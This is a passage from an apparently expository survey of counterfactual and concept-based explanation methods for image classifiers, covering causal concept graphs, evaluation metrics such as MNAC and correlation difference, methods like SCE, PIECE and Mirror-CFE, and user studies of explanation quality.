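*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combines a causal model of the concepts, a generator that draws a picture for any combination of them, and the classifier. To explain the classifier's answer for a picture of a person, the method sets one concept, works out how probable each combination of its effects is for that person, draws each combination, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that change the answer.

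In one example, a classifier correctly labels a woman in a CelebA photograph "young". In the causal graph, age influences grey hair and glasses, so the generator produces four older versions of her: one with grey hair, one with glasses, one with both and one with neither. The classifier still labels the version with neither "young", but labels the other three "old". If the concepts were independent, ageing her would add neither grey hair nor glasses, and the probability of "old" would be 0, compared with 0.121 under the causal graph.

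That number depends heavily on how often the people in CelebA go grey. The model's parameters imply a probability of about 7.4% that ageing would have turned this woman's hair grey, and a probability of about 5% for glasses would account for the rest. If the probability for grey hair were 70%, the number would be about 0.72 with the same classifier and the same four pictures. Bjøru and colleagues note that a user could rebalance the model to match the general population.

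Setting grey hair directly avoids this dependence because nothing else in the graph depends on it. Among people without grey hair whom the classifier labelled young, adding it changed the label for 58.0% of men and 18.1% of women. The researchers caution that the poorer quality of the grey-haired pictures may have contributed to these results.

### The graph is an assumption, and so is its absence

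One objection is that someone has to supply the causal graph. For CelebA, Bjøru and colleagues used software to find which attributes depend on each other and a language model to choose the direction of each arrow. They forced age and sex to be independent, although the two are correlated in the data, and kept an arrow from sex to smiling that they concede may not be a true causal process. Data alone can't determine the right graph, because several graphs can fit the same data even with only two features.

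Errors in the causal graph can change the result of an edit. Kladny and colleagues used images of digits in which thicker strokes cause brighter ones. With the correct arrow, changing the thickness gave the same brightness whichever distance measure they chose, but with the arrow reversed, the result depended on the measure. Even a correct graph may not be enough. Bjøru and colleagues warn that two causal models consistent with the same data can give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty.

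Kocaoglu and colleagues point out that treating the labels as independent amounts to using a graph with no arrows. A method without a graph therefore also relies on an assumption, but an unstated one. Bjøru and colleagues tested a classifier of attractiveness. Adding makeup to young women changed 35.3% of its "unattractive" answers when they treated the concepts as independent, and 41.0% when they used their graph. Every causal model that fitted both the graph and the data gave between 40.1% and 44.2%. But the graph assumes that makeup affects whether a nose looks pointy, and Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on that attribute hardly more often than chance.

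The reply works against anyone who thinks an isolated edit shows what would happen if a person aged. It is weaker when the question concerns only the classifier, because a user can test how the classifier responds to grey hair on a young face without assuming that such faces are common. However, the result of an isolated edit depends on which features are held fixed. An edit to "young" can change hair, skin and every other sign of age if no other feature is fixed, but it has no effect if all the visible signs are. The total effect of a causal edit does not depend on this list, so a user needs the list to interpret an isolated edit and the causal graph to interpret a causal one. Pertinent negatives fit isolated edits better, because they are defined by what is absent from the input.

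### Additions that require a removal

Isolated edits are impossible when features exclude each other, as Goyal and colleagues note. Replacing one hair colour with another, for example, deletes the first. CEM-MAF's rule of adding features without deleting any therefore allows a second hair colour but not a replacement, and one of Luss and colleagues' explanations adds a second colour to a young man's hair. The rule can steer the search towards two-tone hair even if that isn't the most useful contrast.

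Less obvious conflicts arise when one feature hides another. Heavy makeup and bags under the eyes are both on CEM-MAF's list, and makeup often covers the bags. A strict version of the rule would forbid adding makeup that hides them. It would also forbid most causal edits of age, because they replace another hair colour with grey.

For hair, the simplest fix is to treat colour as one feature with several values. Goyal and colleagues extend their measure to such features by comparing one value with another, such as black with brown. This makes the contrast clear, but the edit now replaces one colour with another instead of only adding a feature, so the explanation is an ordinary counterfactual and not a pertinent negative.

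When a feature hides or causes others, the rule could apply only to the feature the user sets and ignore the changes that follow from it. Kladny and colleagues count changes similarly. Their program limits how many background causes may change, so the baldness that followed from changing the woman's sex did not count against the limit.

### Counting the attributes that changed

Most evaluations count every visible change. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) relies on an oracle, a separate network that decides whether each of CelebA's 40 attributes is present:

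MNAC = average over pictures of the number of attributes for which O(edited) ≠ O(original),

where O is the oracle's yes-or-no answer. Researchers usually treat a low count as better. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced DiME, reports 3.72 for edits of smiles, against 4.63 for an earlier VAE-based method, DiVE. But smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth are all on the list, so an ordinary broad smile can already count as three changes.

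The DiME paper itself argues that low counts can mislead. If a classifier relies on several correlated features, a method that reveals them all gets a worse count than one that edits only the main feature. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* likewise warns that a high count may blame the method for correlations that the classifier learned. DiME's alternative is the correlation difference:

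CD = Σₐ |c_qa − c′_qa|.

Here c_qa is the correlation between the labels for the target attribute q and another attribute a, and c′_qa is the correlation between the changes that the edits make to the two attributes. Lower scores are better. DiME had a clear lead over DiVE in the count but was barely ahead on this measure, scoring 2.30 to DiVE's 2.36. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) reports both measures.

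MNAC favours edits that change one feature alone, while the correlation difference favours edits that change correlated features together. It does so even when the classifier doesn't use the correlation, because it compares the edits with the data and not with the classifier. In one of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green, a correlation of 0.8, yet the network did not use colour. The ideal edit would rotate the bar and leave its colour alone, but the correlation difference would penalise that edit by 0.8.

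The oracle's mistakes affect both measures. If the oracle changed its answer at random for 5% of the attributes, an edit that altered nothing would score 2. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), which introduced DiVE, reports a study in which 20 people examined edits of 160 faces. The study also assessed the oracle and found a statistically significant correlation for its predictions, but this doesn't show how often the oracle is wrong about each attribute.

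Counting only the attributes that people label consistently would remove some of the noise. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) separated subjective attributes from the rest by its own criteria, and the split largely matched the agreement rates that Wu and colleagues measured. But people label only 12 of the 40 attributes consistently, if the standard is 95% agreement, and CelebA's own labels can be wrong even for those. Wu and colleagues found no beard on 39% of the faces that CelebA labels as bearded. An oracle trained on these labels may report that an edit added a beard where nobody would see one.

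## Does the edit show what the classifier uses or what the generator has learned?

The generator limits which edits a search can reach, and the classifier determines which of those edits change its answer. The user sees only the combined result. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) that such methods explain one black box with another. An unexpected edit may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's model of what images look like, or a search that went wrong.

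### What a generator can hide or add

Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays adds 1 point towards "ill" for each unit of shadow on the lungs, and 3 points for each unit of a faint stripe pattern that one make of scanner leaves. If the generator learned from images without stripes, it can't draw them, so the search will add shadow instead, and the user will conclude that the classifier relies on shadow.

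Whether that conclusion is wrong depends on the question. In a hospital whose scanner leaves no stripes, shadow is what separates the images the classifier labels "ill" from the rest. But the explanation becomes misleading if someone moves the classifier to a hospital with the other scanner.

A search without a generator could find the stripes, but it would probably mix them with a lot of noise. A real classifier has thousands of unrealistic directions that raise its score, and most of them don't correspond to anything a person could name. As the earlier calculation with 150,528 colour values showed, steps too small to see can add up to a large change in score.

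In the DiDAE paper, Bender and colleagues give three conditions for a faithful edit. The edited image must be realistic, its close neighbours must also get the new class, and the change must point almost in the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. No edit for the X-ray classifier can meet all three. A realistic edit changes only the shadow, so the cosine between the edit and the classifier's direction, (1, 3), is 1/√10, about 0.32, when it should be close to 1.

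The condition on direction also conflicts with changing one feature at a time. For the blond-hair classifier with weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, an edit that changes only hair colour has a cosine of 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82, with the weight vector. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check these conditions directly for real images, and use indirect measures instead.

A generator can also add details that the classifier does not use, such as the blue eyes that may have come from Stable Diffusion. The risk depends on how a method uses its generator. Cao and colleagues distinguish methods that feed an already trained generator's images to the classifier and search the generator's latent space from methods that train the generator on the classifier's outputs. Training on those outputs teaches the generator what images with each label look like, including features that merely accompany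 the label. If most faces that the classifier labels "smiling" wear lipstick, the generator may add lipstick whenever it adds a smile. In a latent search, the classifier's gradient does not favor lipstick if the classifier does not use it, although the generator may still link lipstick with smiling.

*GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series classifiers, reports that a more powerful generator can raise an explanation's measured faithfulness while making that measurement less meaningful. It therefore tests the generator separately.

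### Realistic edits can still be adversarial

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes an attack on data whose manifold is known exactly. The data are points on spheres, and a point's distance from the centre determines its class. The attack moves a point in up to 1,000 small steps and rescales it to its original distance after each one. Every point it reaches is therefore on the manifold and still belongs to its original class, yet the classifier gets some of them wrong.

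*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports adversarial examples on manifolds that generators had learned from images of handwritten characters, clothes and faces. Many of them change the boldness or small details of a character, and some are meaningful edits, such as removing its tail. That makes it hard to separate attacks from explanations. Removing the tail is a good counterfactual if people would also give the edited character a new label, and an attack if they wouldn't. Even as an attack, it correctly shows that the classifier responds to the tail in that picture, but a user may mistake a quirk of one picture for a general rule.

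Staying on the manifold does make attacks harder. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), attacks restricted to an approximate manifold had to change MNIST digits 3.6 times as much as unrestricted attacks did. The factors were 6.2 and 5.7 for two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports a stronger effect for a classifier trained on 66 million artificial images. Restricting the attack to the manifold made it over 90% less effective, and the images that remained vulnerable were also harder for people to classify. Few classifiers are trained on that much accurately labelled data, and the paper notes that this robustness becomes harder to achieve as the number of dimensions grows.

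### Three aims and a smoothed classifier

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have focused too narrowly on realistic images and small changes. They would rather have a poor image that correctly shows what the classifier uses than a beautiful one that doesn't.

Bender and colleagues adopt three aims that Swartout and Moore proposed for expert systems in 1993. Fidelity means the edit is plausible and the classifier responds to it strongly, not just because of a local irregularity. Understandability means only a few features change, and a person can interpret them. Sufficiency means the user gets enough different edits of the same picture to act on, since a classifier may rely on several features. These aims can conflict with making the smallest change. If a face is almost on the boundary between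 "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to unrelated pixels may be enough to change the classifier's answer, but Bender and colleagues would rather change the mouth decisively and leave everything else alone.

Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), deals with local irregularities by smoothing the classifier. Suppose that the score along some realistic direction x is

s = x + 0.1 sin(50x).

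The ripples are only 0.1 high, but the slope is 1 + 5cos(50x), which swings between −4 and 6. A search that follows this slope can get stuck in a ripple or cross the decision boundary on the crest of one. The average slope over a whole ripple is 1, which matches the overall trend. Computing such averages for images would be slow, so SCE and the later SCE-LITE-HQ follow the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier.

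Both methods also use a diffusion model, a mask that limits the changes, and a lock that keeps a second explanation from repeating the first. SCE stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes, so an edit that changes only the copy's prediction doesn't count.

Smoothing suits someone who wants to know what the classifier responds to in general. But if a ripple determined the classifier's answer for one picture, a person investigating that picture would want to see the ripple, and smoothing may remove it.

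### Does the flip survive in a retrained copy?

To measure fidelity, Bender and colleagues use the test behind the confirmed flips in the DiDAE comparison. They train another imitation of the classifier from different random weights and compute

survival rate = edits that change both networks' answers / edits that change the original's answer.

They call this the non-adversarial rate. Many adversarial edits exploit the exact weights of one network, whereas adding a real smile should affect any network that has learned to detect smiles. The test still lets through edits that fool both networks. It also probably favours SCE, because SCE's search already follows a copy of the classifier.

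Surviving flips don't show that an edit has found the right feature, and for an ordinary classifier nobody knows which feature that is. Bender and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts in three collections of images:

- In the tagged version of CelebA, a mark resembling a copyright tag appears in the bottom right corner and correlates with smiling.
- Square consists of artificial pictures of a square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the class, but the background's brightness correlates with it and covers more pixels, so the classifier learns to rely on the background.
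- In their selection from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

The table compares SCE with the diffusion methods ACE, DiME and FastDiME. Each cell gives the flip rate, followed by the survival rate among those flips, both in percent.

| Classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
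| Smiling | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
| Blond hair | 51.0 / 80.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smiling, tagged (ResNet-18) | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Smiling, tagged (vision transformer) | 59.0 / 54.6 | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
| Square (ResNet-18) | 3.4 / 100.0 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
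| Camelyon17 (ResNet-18) | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

For the tagged faces and ResNet-18, DiME had a flip rate of 88.5% and SCE had one of 94.0%. Multiplying each flip rate by its survival rate gives the share of attempts that produced a surviving flip, which was only 11% for DiME and 94% for SCE. DiME also uses a diffusion model, so having a generator evidently wasn't enough to prevent edits that worked on just one network.

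SCE did not always do best. On ordinary smiles, 75% of its attempts produced a surviving flip, the lowest share of the four methods, while ACE reached 97%. On Camelyon17, SCE had the lowest flip rate and only a small lead in surviving flips, with 53% of attempts against 46.5% for FastDiME. Its results on the tagged faces were much weaker when the classifier was a vision transformer. Bender and colleagues count SCE as first in survival on five of the six tasks. This count leaves out ACE's 100% on Square, presumably because ACE changed only 3.4% of the answers there.

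### Finding the planted shortcut

Another measure tests whether the edits change the feature that matters most to the classifier. It divides the rate at which the edits change that feature by the rate at which the feature dominates the classifier's answers, so a perfect score is 100%. On Square, where the background dominates, SCE scored 103.9%, ACE 36.7%, FastDiME 7.4% and DiME 0%. SCE's edits therefore slightly overstated the background's role, and DiME's successful edits never revealed the shortcut. On Camelyon17, SCE scored 64.8% and FastDiME 64.5%.

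Bender and colleagues also tested what each part of SCE contributes by removing one part at a time. They did this only on Square:

| Part removed | Flip rate | Survival rate | Dominant feature score | Error removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| Diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 32.8% |
| Smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Limits on how much changes | 100.0% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 68.7% |
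| Lock against repetition | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

This is good evidence against giving up generators altogether. Without the diffusion model, the survival rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, and the edits revealed the shortcut about half as well. The smoothed copy was even more important, because without it the search hardly ever changed the classifier's answer. The 50% survival rate in that row is therefore based on very few edits.

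The experiment doesn't test what happens when the generator can't draw the shortcut. Square has only four varying factors, including the background's brightness, and a diffusion model can easily learn them all. The tags and the two hospitals' tissue images were also in the data. None of the planted shortcuts resembles the scanner stripes, which were missing from the generator's training data, so the benchmark can't measure how often realistic edits hide such a cue.

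### Repairing the classifier as a test of the edits

The last column of the table comes from a repair like the one for freight cars, but it uses a network that identifies the true classes, instead of a person, to select which edits keep their original label. Edits that miss the shortcut should reduce the classifier's error much less. On the tagged faces with ResNet-18, SCE's edits removed 69.6% of the error, ACE's 37.8%, FastDiME's 8.3% and DiME's 3.0%.

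Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, ran similar repairs with 1,000 images per task. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, before the repair and after repairs with each method's edits:

| Task | Before repair | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
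| Square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, tagged | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

SCE again performs best, but the other methods' results depend heavily on the setup. FastDiME's edits removed about 76% of the error on Square here, whereas in the earlier paper they made the classifier slightly worse. ACE was almost as good as SCE on the tagged faces.

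The same paper includes a shortcut that occurs naturally in the data. A classifier of follicles in rat ovaries had to distinguish two stages of growth by the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are usually larger, and size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the 1,507 images. Repairing the classifier with SCE's edits raised its average accuracy over the four groups from 65.9% to 83.9%, compared with 79.8% for the best competing repair method.

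The example pictures give more direct evidence of whether an edit reflects the classifier or the generator. Before the repair, SCE changed the size of the follicles, and afterwards it changed the inner cells. On the tagged faces, it changed the tag before the repair and the facial expression afterwards. The diffusion model takes no information from the classifier. If it alone had determined these edits, they would have stayed the same, so the difference most likely comes from the classifier. Bender and colleagues show only a few such pictures, but anyone with two versions of a classifier can run this test.

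### Editing the classifier's own features

Another remedy is to make the change inside the classifier. Most image classifiers turn a picture into a vector of features and then compute the class scores from that vector with a linear formula. A program can change these features without a generator's latent space.

Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, describe a method called PIECE that looks for features with unusual values. Suppose the classifier reads a handwritten 8 as a 3. For each feature, PIECE models how often it is active among the training images that the classifier labels 8, and how strong it usually is when active:

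p(x) = 1 − θ if x = 0, and θ · f(x) if x > 0.

Here θ is the probability that the feature is active, and f describes its strength. If a feature is active in 98% of the 8s with an average strength of 2, but is zero in the misread picture, that zero has a probability of 2%. PIECE treats anything below 5% as exceptional. If raising the feature also favours "8", PIECE sets it to its expected value of about 2. It also sets every other exceptional feature that counts against the new class to its expected value.

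The result is a vector, so PIECE still needs a GAN to produce an image. It searches the GAN's outputs for the image whose classifier features are closest to the new vector. If the GAN can't produce an image with those features, the user sees the closest one it can produce. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), an earlier version of PIECE retrieved the closest training image instead. That image is real, but it may differ from the original in many irrelevant ways.

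Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on 163 digits. They ran the classifier on each edited picture 1,000 times, switching off random parts of the classifier each time. Its average confidence in the new class was 0.99 for PIECE and 0.62 for the next best method, the 2018 Contrastive Explanation Method. PIECE's pictures were also less than half as far from the nearest training image, measured in the classifier's features. Both results measure plausibility, not faithfulness. PIECE also had an advantage because it changes all the exceptional features that count against the new class, while two of its four competitors stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed. Going well past the decision boundary makes a picture look more typical of its new class, but makes it harder to tell which changes were needed to cross the boundary.

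### Adding concepts without making a picture

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid the generator by not drawing anything. They learn concept activation vectors for 168 named concepts, such as stripes, snow or blurriness, each from about 200 examples. For a misclassified picture with features h, the program then chooses an amount wᵢ of each concept direction cᵢ to minimise

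loss(h + Σ wᵢcᵢ) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂.

The loss is low when the classifier gives the correct answer, and the penalties favour a short list of concepts. One unit of a concept is the largest amount found in the images used to learn it. The program can't add a concept that the picture already contains or remove one that is absent, and it can't exceed the range seen in those images. If a zebra's stripes are too faint and the classifier labels it a dog, the program may output "add stripes". An explanation that only adds concepts is close to a pertinent negative, but this method may also remove concepts.

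To test it, the researchers trained 20 classifiers to recognise five kinds of animal and planted one shortcut in each classifier's training data. For one classifier, every training picture of a dog contained snow. They then showed each classifier pictures without the shortcut and checked whether the method ranked the missing concept among its top three. The method did so 95% of the time, compared with 73% for an earlier concept method. Testing each concept separately, without joint optimisation, already reached 91%.

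The control provides the most informative result. When the researchers ran the method on the same pictures with a classifier that had no planted shortcut, the concept appeared in the top three only 4% of the time. The explanation therefore depended on what the classifier had learned, not just on the list of concepts or the choice of pictures.

The method also found plausible problems in medical classifiers. One chest X-ray classifier had been trained only on frontal views, and for all 150 misclassified side views, the method's strongest recommendation was to remove the concept "lateral view". No edit of the image could do that convincingly. But because the method produces no picture, the user has to trust that the direction for a concept has the right meaning and that some real image would have the altered features. If the relevant concept isn't on the list, the method can only suggest related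 ones.

### A decoder for the classifier's features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, also change the classifier's features, and train a decoder to draw the result. Let s(z) = w·z + b be the new class's lead over the original class, where z is the feature vector. The lead is negative at first. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves the vector straight towards and then through the decision boundary:

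z_k = z − 2k · s(z) · w / ‖w‖².

The lead at z_k is (1 − 2k) · s(z). If it starts at −3, it reaches 0 at k = 0.5, 0.6 at k = 0.6, and 3 at k = 1, where z_k is the mirror image of the original vector. The user can watch the picture change as k rises. The paper's formula divides by ‖w‖ only once, so it gives the same result only if w has length 1.

The confidence the classifier should have at each point is known exactly, and in tests on digits, clothes and blood cells, its confidence on the decoded pictures matched the intended value to within 3 percentage points on average. This is a useful check, but the decoder is explicitly trained to produce that confidence. It can do so by drawing the right feature or by adding noise that has the same effect on the classifier. When Chowdhury and colleagues penalised the decoder for straying from the original picture, it learned to add invisible noise.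 They replaced that penalty with one that makes distances between pictures match distances between their features.

One test for remaining noise is to blur the edited pictures and run the classifier again. On digits, blurring reduced the share classified as the intended class from 100% to 74% for an ordinary pixel attack and to 79% for C3LT, a generator-based method. For Mirror-CFE's earliest successful edits, the share fell only from 100% to 99%.

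However, the blur test is not reliable on other images. On blood cells, 99% of the pixel attack's edits survived it. Chowdhury and colleagues describe several of Mirror-CFE's earliest edits of clothes and blood cells as adversarial, yet 99% of the edits on those datasets also survived. Larger values of k gave more meaningful pictures but changed more than the classifier needed.

### Borrowing pixel values from real scans

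Kelly and colleagues use neither a generator nor a decoder. To find out what would make a classifier call a healthy brain scan diseased, their program takes these steps:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased.
2. Look up a small set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the label when the rest is blank. In one version of the method, removing these pixels from the full scan must also change the label.
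3. List the brightness values of those pixels.
4. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, in the same position, and move each pixel inside it towards the nearest value on the list.
5. Continue until the classifier answers "diseased". If it never does, try a larger rectangle.

The stricter version changed the classifier's answer for 85% of 560 brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of 277 images of skin lesions within a distance of 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model often needed much larger changes, and the GAN turned different scans into nearly identical ones. The generators succeeded more often on the skin images when the distance limit was higher.

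This approach can reveal crude weaknesses that a generator would hide. If brightening a small rectangle is enough to make the classifier predict "tumour", a doctor should know, even though the result looks nothing like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues argue that this kind of audit doesn't need realistic images.

Kelly and colleagues also claim that every modification is traceable to evidence that the classifier uses, which seems too strong. The program copies a list of brightness values but not their arrangement, so the tumour's shape and texture are lost. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) describes a method that preserves both by copying whole regions from another image. The brightness lists also come from masked scans, where the classifier may respond to the mask. And because the program looks for a small change that alters the classifier's answer, it may find an adversarial one.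 Kelly and colleagues did not test whether the changes also worked on a retrained copy of the classifier. They leave the question of whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

### Checking each edit on the original classifier

With any method, a user can run the edited picture through the original classifier. SCE does this at every step, and DiDAE does it before counting a flip as verified. The check excludes edits that work only on a linear approximation of the classifier, on a smoothed copy of it, or on a feature vector that no picture has.

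The classifier needs to be run on the unedited reconstruction as well as on the photograph and the final picture, because the generator may have changed the picture before the edit began. Suppose a photograph scores −2.0 for "smiling", its unedited reconstruction scores −0.5, and the reconstruction with a smile scores 0.5. The score rises by 2.5 in total, but the smile added only 1.0 and the generator's imperfect copy added the other 1.5. If the effects add up, putting the same smile on the original photograph would give −1.0, and the classifier's answer would not change.

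The user can also undo parts of an edit. If a picture gains both a smile and lipstick, they can run the classifier on one version with only the smile and another with only the lipstick. If the lipstick makes no difference either alone or together with the smile, it probably reflects what the generator has learned rather than what the classifier uses. This works only if the changes can be separated, and, as with any isolated edit, the result depends on what stays fixed.

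These checks can't reveal a feature that the generator can't draw. Finding the scanner stripes would require a different kind of search, such as Kelly and colleagues' method, or a person who suspects that the stripes matter and adds them by hand. A generator-based search suits questions about the images the classifier normally receives, but an audit for unexpected weaknesses also needs unrealistic edits that no generator would produce.

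### Edits made without a classifier

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, remove the classifier from the process instead of the generator. They start with two collections of images, such as healthy brain scans and scans with tumours. An encoder converts each image into a StyleGAN2 latent representation w, and a further network splits it into two parts:

w ≈ c + s.

The common part c should describe what both collections share, and the salient part s what is specific to one of them. One network learns to predict from c which collection an image came from, and another learns to predict s from c. The splitting network learns to make both predictions fail. To add a tumour to a healthy scan, the program combines that scan's c with the s from a scan with a tumour.

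The separation was good but incomplete. A simple classifier identified which collection a brain scan came from with 58% accuracy using c alone, where chance is 50%, and with 95% accuracy using s. Adding a tumour took 0.25 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for FastDiME, and the results were more realistic, with an FID of 27.5 against 32.4 (lower is better). A separately trained classifier detected 95.3% of the added tumours, compared with 97.7% for ACE, which also changed the pixels about a seventh as much.

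He and Gori present independence from the classifier as an advantage, because classifier-guided edits may follow the classifier's biases and shortcuts. That independence helps someone studying how tumours look, but an explanation of a classifier should reveal those biases. Suppose one classifier detects tumours and another detects a mark that the hospital puts on scans with tumours. He and Gori's method would produce the same edited scan for both. If the edit added both the tumour and the mark, each classifier's output would change, and the edited scan would not show that the reasons were different.

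Their edits therefore describe a difference between two collections of images, and even that description is not unique. He and Gori acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, the data don't determine how to divide an image into common and salient parts, and that their method can't establish what causes what.

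## Do people understand these explanations?

An edit can reflect the classifier correctly without the viewer learning anything from it. Researchers have mainly tested explanations by asking participants to rate them, to predict the classifier's answers, or to find the classifier's faults, such as reliance on a shortcut. Ratings show whether participants like an explanation, but a good rating doesn't guarantee success at either of the other two tasks. For example, a user may find "add high cheekbones" clear and never notice that the classifier also responds to lipstick.

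Researchers rarely test these explanations with people. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, cite a survey which found that about 30% of papers on counterfactual methods included a user test, and only 7% used one to compare competing methods.

### Ratings of usefulness

Luss and colleagues asked people to rate CEM-MAF in two surveys, each with 100 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They accepted only people who worked in information technology. Each participant completed 24 trials with CelebA faces. A trial began with a face, the classifier's answer in words and one explanation. The participant rated the explanation's usefulness on a five-point scale, from not understanding it to completely understanding which features the system had used. An explanation by a different method then appeared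 below, and the participant rated how much it added.

In the first survey, participants rated CEM-MAF slightly above LIME and Grad-CAM on both questions. Against Grad-CAM, the p-values were 0.0018 for usefulness and 0.0006 for added value, so these differences, though small, are unlikely to be due to chance. The second survey showed pertinent negatives and pertinent positives as separate explanations. Most of the advantage came from the pertinent negatives, while the pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM.

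Much of this preference may come from the form of the explanations. Pertinent negatives named the missing feature in words, whereas the other explanations highlighted parts of the picture for participants to interpret. Luss and colleagues also credit the directness of the text, and suggest adding descriptions to the visual methods. They limited LIME to as many superpixels as the pertinent positive had, which equalised how much of the picture was shown. But participants found explanations with few superpixels less useful, so the limit probably lowered LIME's ratings.

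Ratings can't expose a wrong explanation either, such as "high cheekbones" when the classifier actually responded to a longer mouth.

Luss and colleagues give three reasons for relying on ratings. People can classify a facial expression without help, so a test of their own decisions would show little. Asking them to adjust an input's features works for tabular data but not for images. Asking them to guess the classifier's answer would probably favour methods that show more of the picture. The first reason is sound, but the other two obstacles can be overcome. Delaney and colleagues gave people a drawing tool, and other researchers have asked people to predict the classifier's answers on pictures it often gets wrong.

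### Recognising and naming an edit

*Explaining in Style* reports two tests of whether people can recognise what a StylEx coordinate changes. In one, participants watched two animations of the same coordinate changing in different pictures, then chose which of two further animations showed that coordinate again, so guessing would be right half the time. The comparison method uses the coordinates of an ordinary GAN that differ most between the classes.

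| Classifier | Comparison method | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent gender | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Apparent age | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% |

The two methods did equally well on leaves, although the comparison method's coordinates affected the classifier's output far less. People can evidently recognise an edit even when it hardly changes that output.

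In the other test, a different group described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the coordinate with the largest effect on apparent age. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, the descriptions all shared at least one word. The same was true for fewer than half of the comparison method's coordinates.

In *[Re] Explaining in Style* (2022), van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues repeated both tests with 30 people each. Participants matched the animations correctly 94.0% of the time for gender and 97.8% for age, close to the original figures. The age test reused the original team's published animations, so it confirms how people judge those animations but doesn't show that a newly trained StylEx would produce equally clear ones.

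Participants' descriptions agreed less than those in the original study. For a moustache, 93% of participants used the same word, and for glasses 90% did. But for a change in skin tone, the most common word was "bright", at 37%. Van de Geijn and colleagues call this the only coordinate without a majority word, but their table contains another, for which 30% wrote "tooth". Some participants who used the same word may also have meant different changes. For one coordinate, 77% wrote "eye" but only 47% mentioned colour.

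A second replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models at a lower resolution and tested them on 54 people. It supports the original findings more cautiously, describing the attributes as identifiable "to a certain degree". Changing more attributes also made the pictures less realistic, as measured by FID.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

*GANterfactual* (2022) describes a study in which people were asked to predict a classifier's answers, which none of the StylEx tests did. The classifier detects pneumonia from cloudy areas in chest X-rays. The researchers trained a GAN to turn healthy X-rays into cloudy ones, and cloudy ones into healthy ones, while changing the classifier's answer.

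The study's final analysis covers 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each participant saw one kind of explanation: an edited X-ray, the regions chosen by LIME, or a heat map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the classifier's score back through the network to the pixels. A slider blended the original picture into the explanation. Participants predicted the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays and learned its actual answer after each. The classifier was wrong about half of these X-rays, so a correct diagnosis did not help participants predict the classifier's answer.

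Afterwards, participants described what they thought the classifier relied on, and rated their satisfaction and trust. The table gives the advantage of the edited X-rays as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Advantage over LRP | Advantage over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
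| Correct descriptions | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust | 0.58 | not significant |

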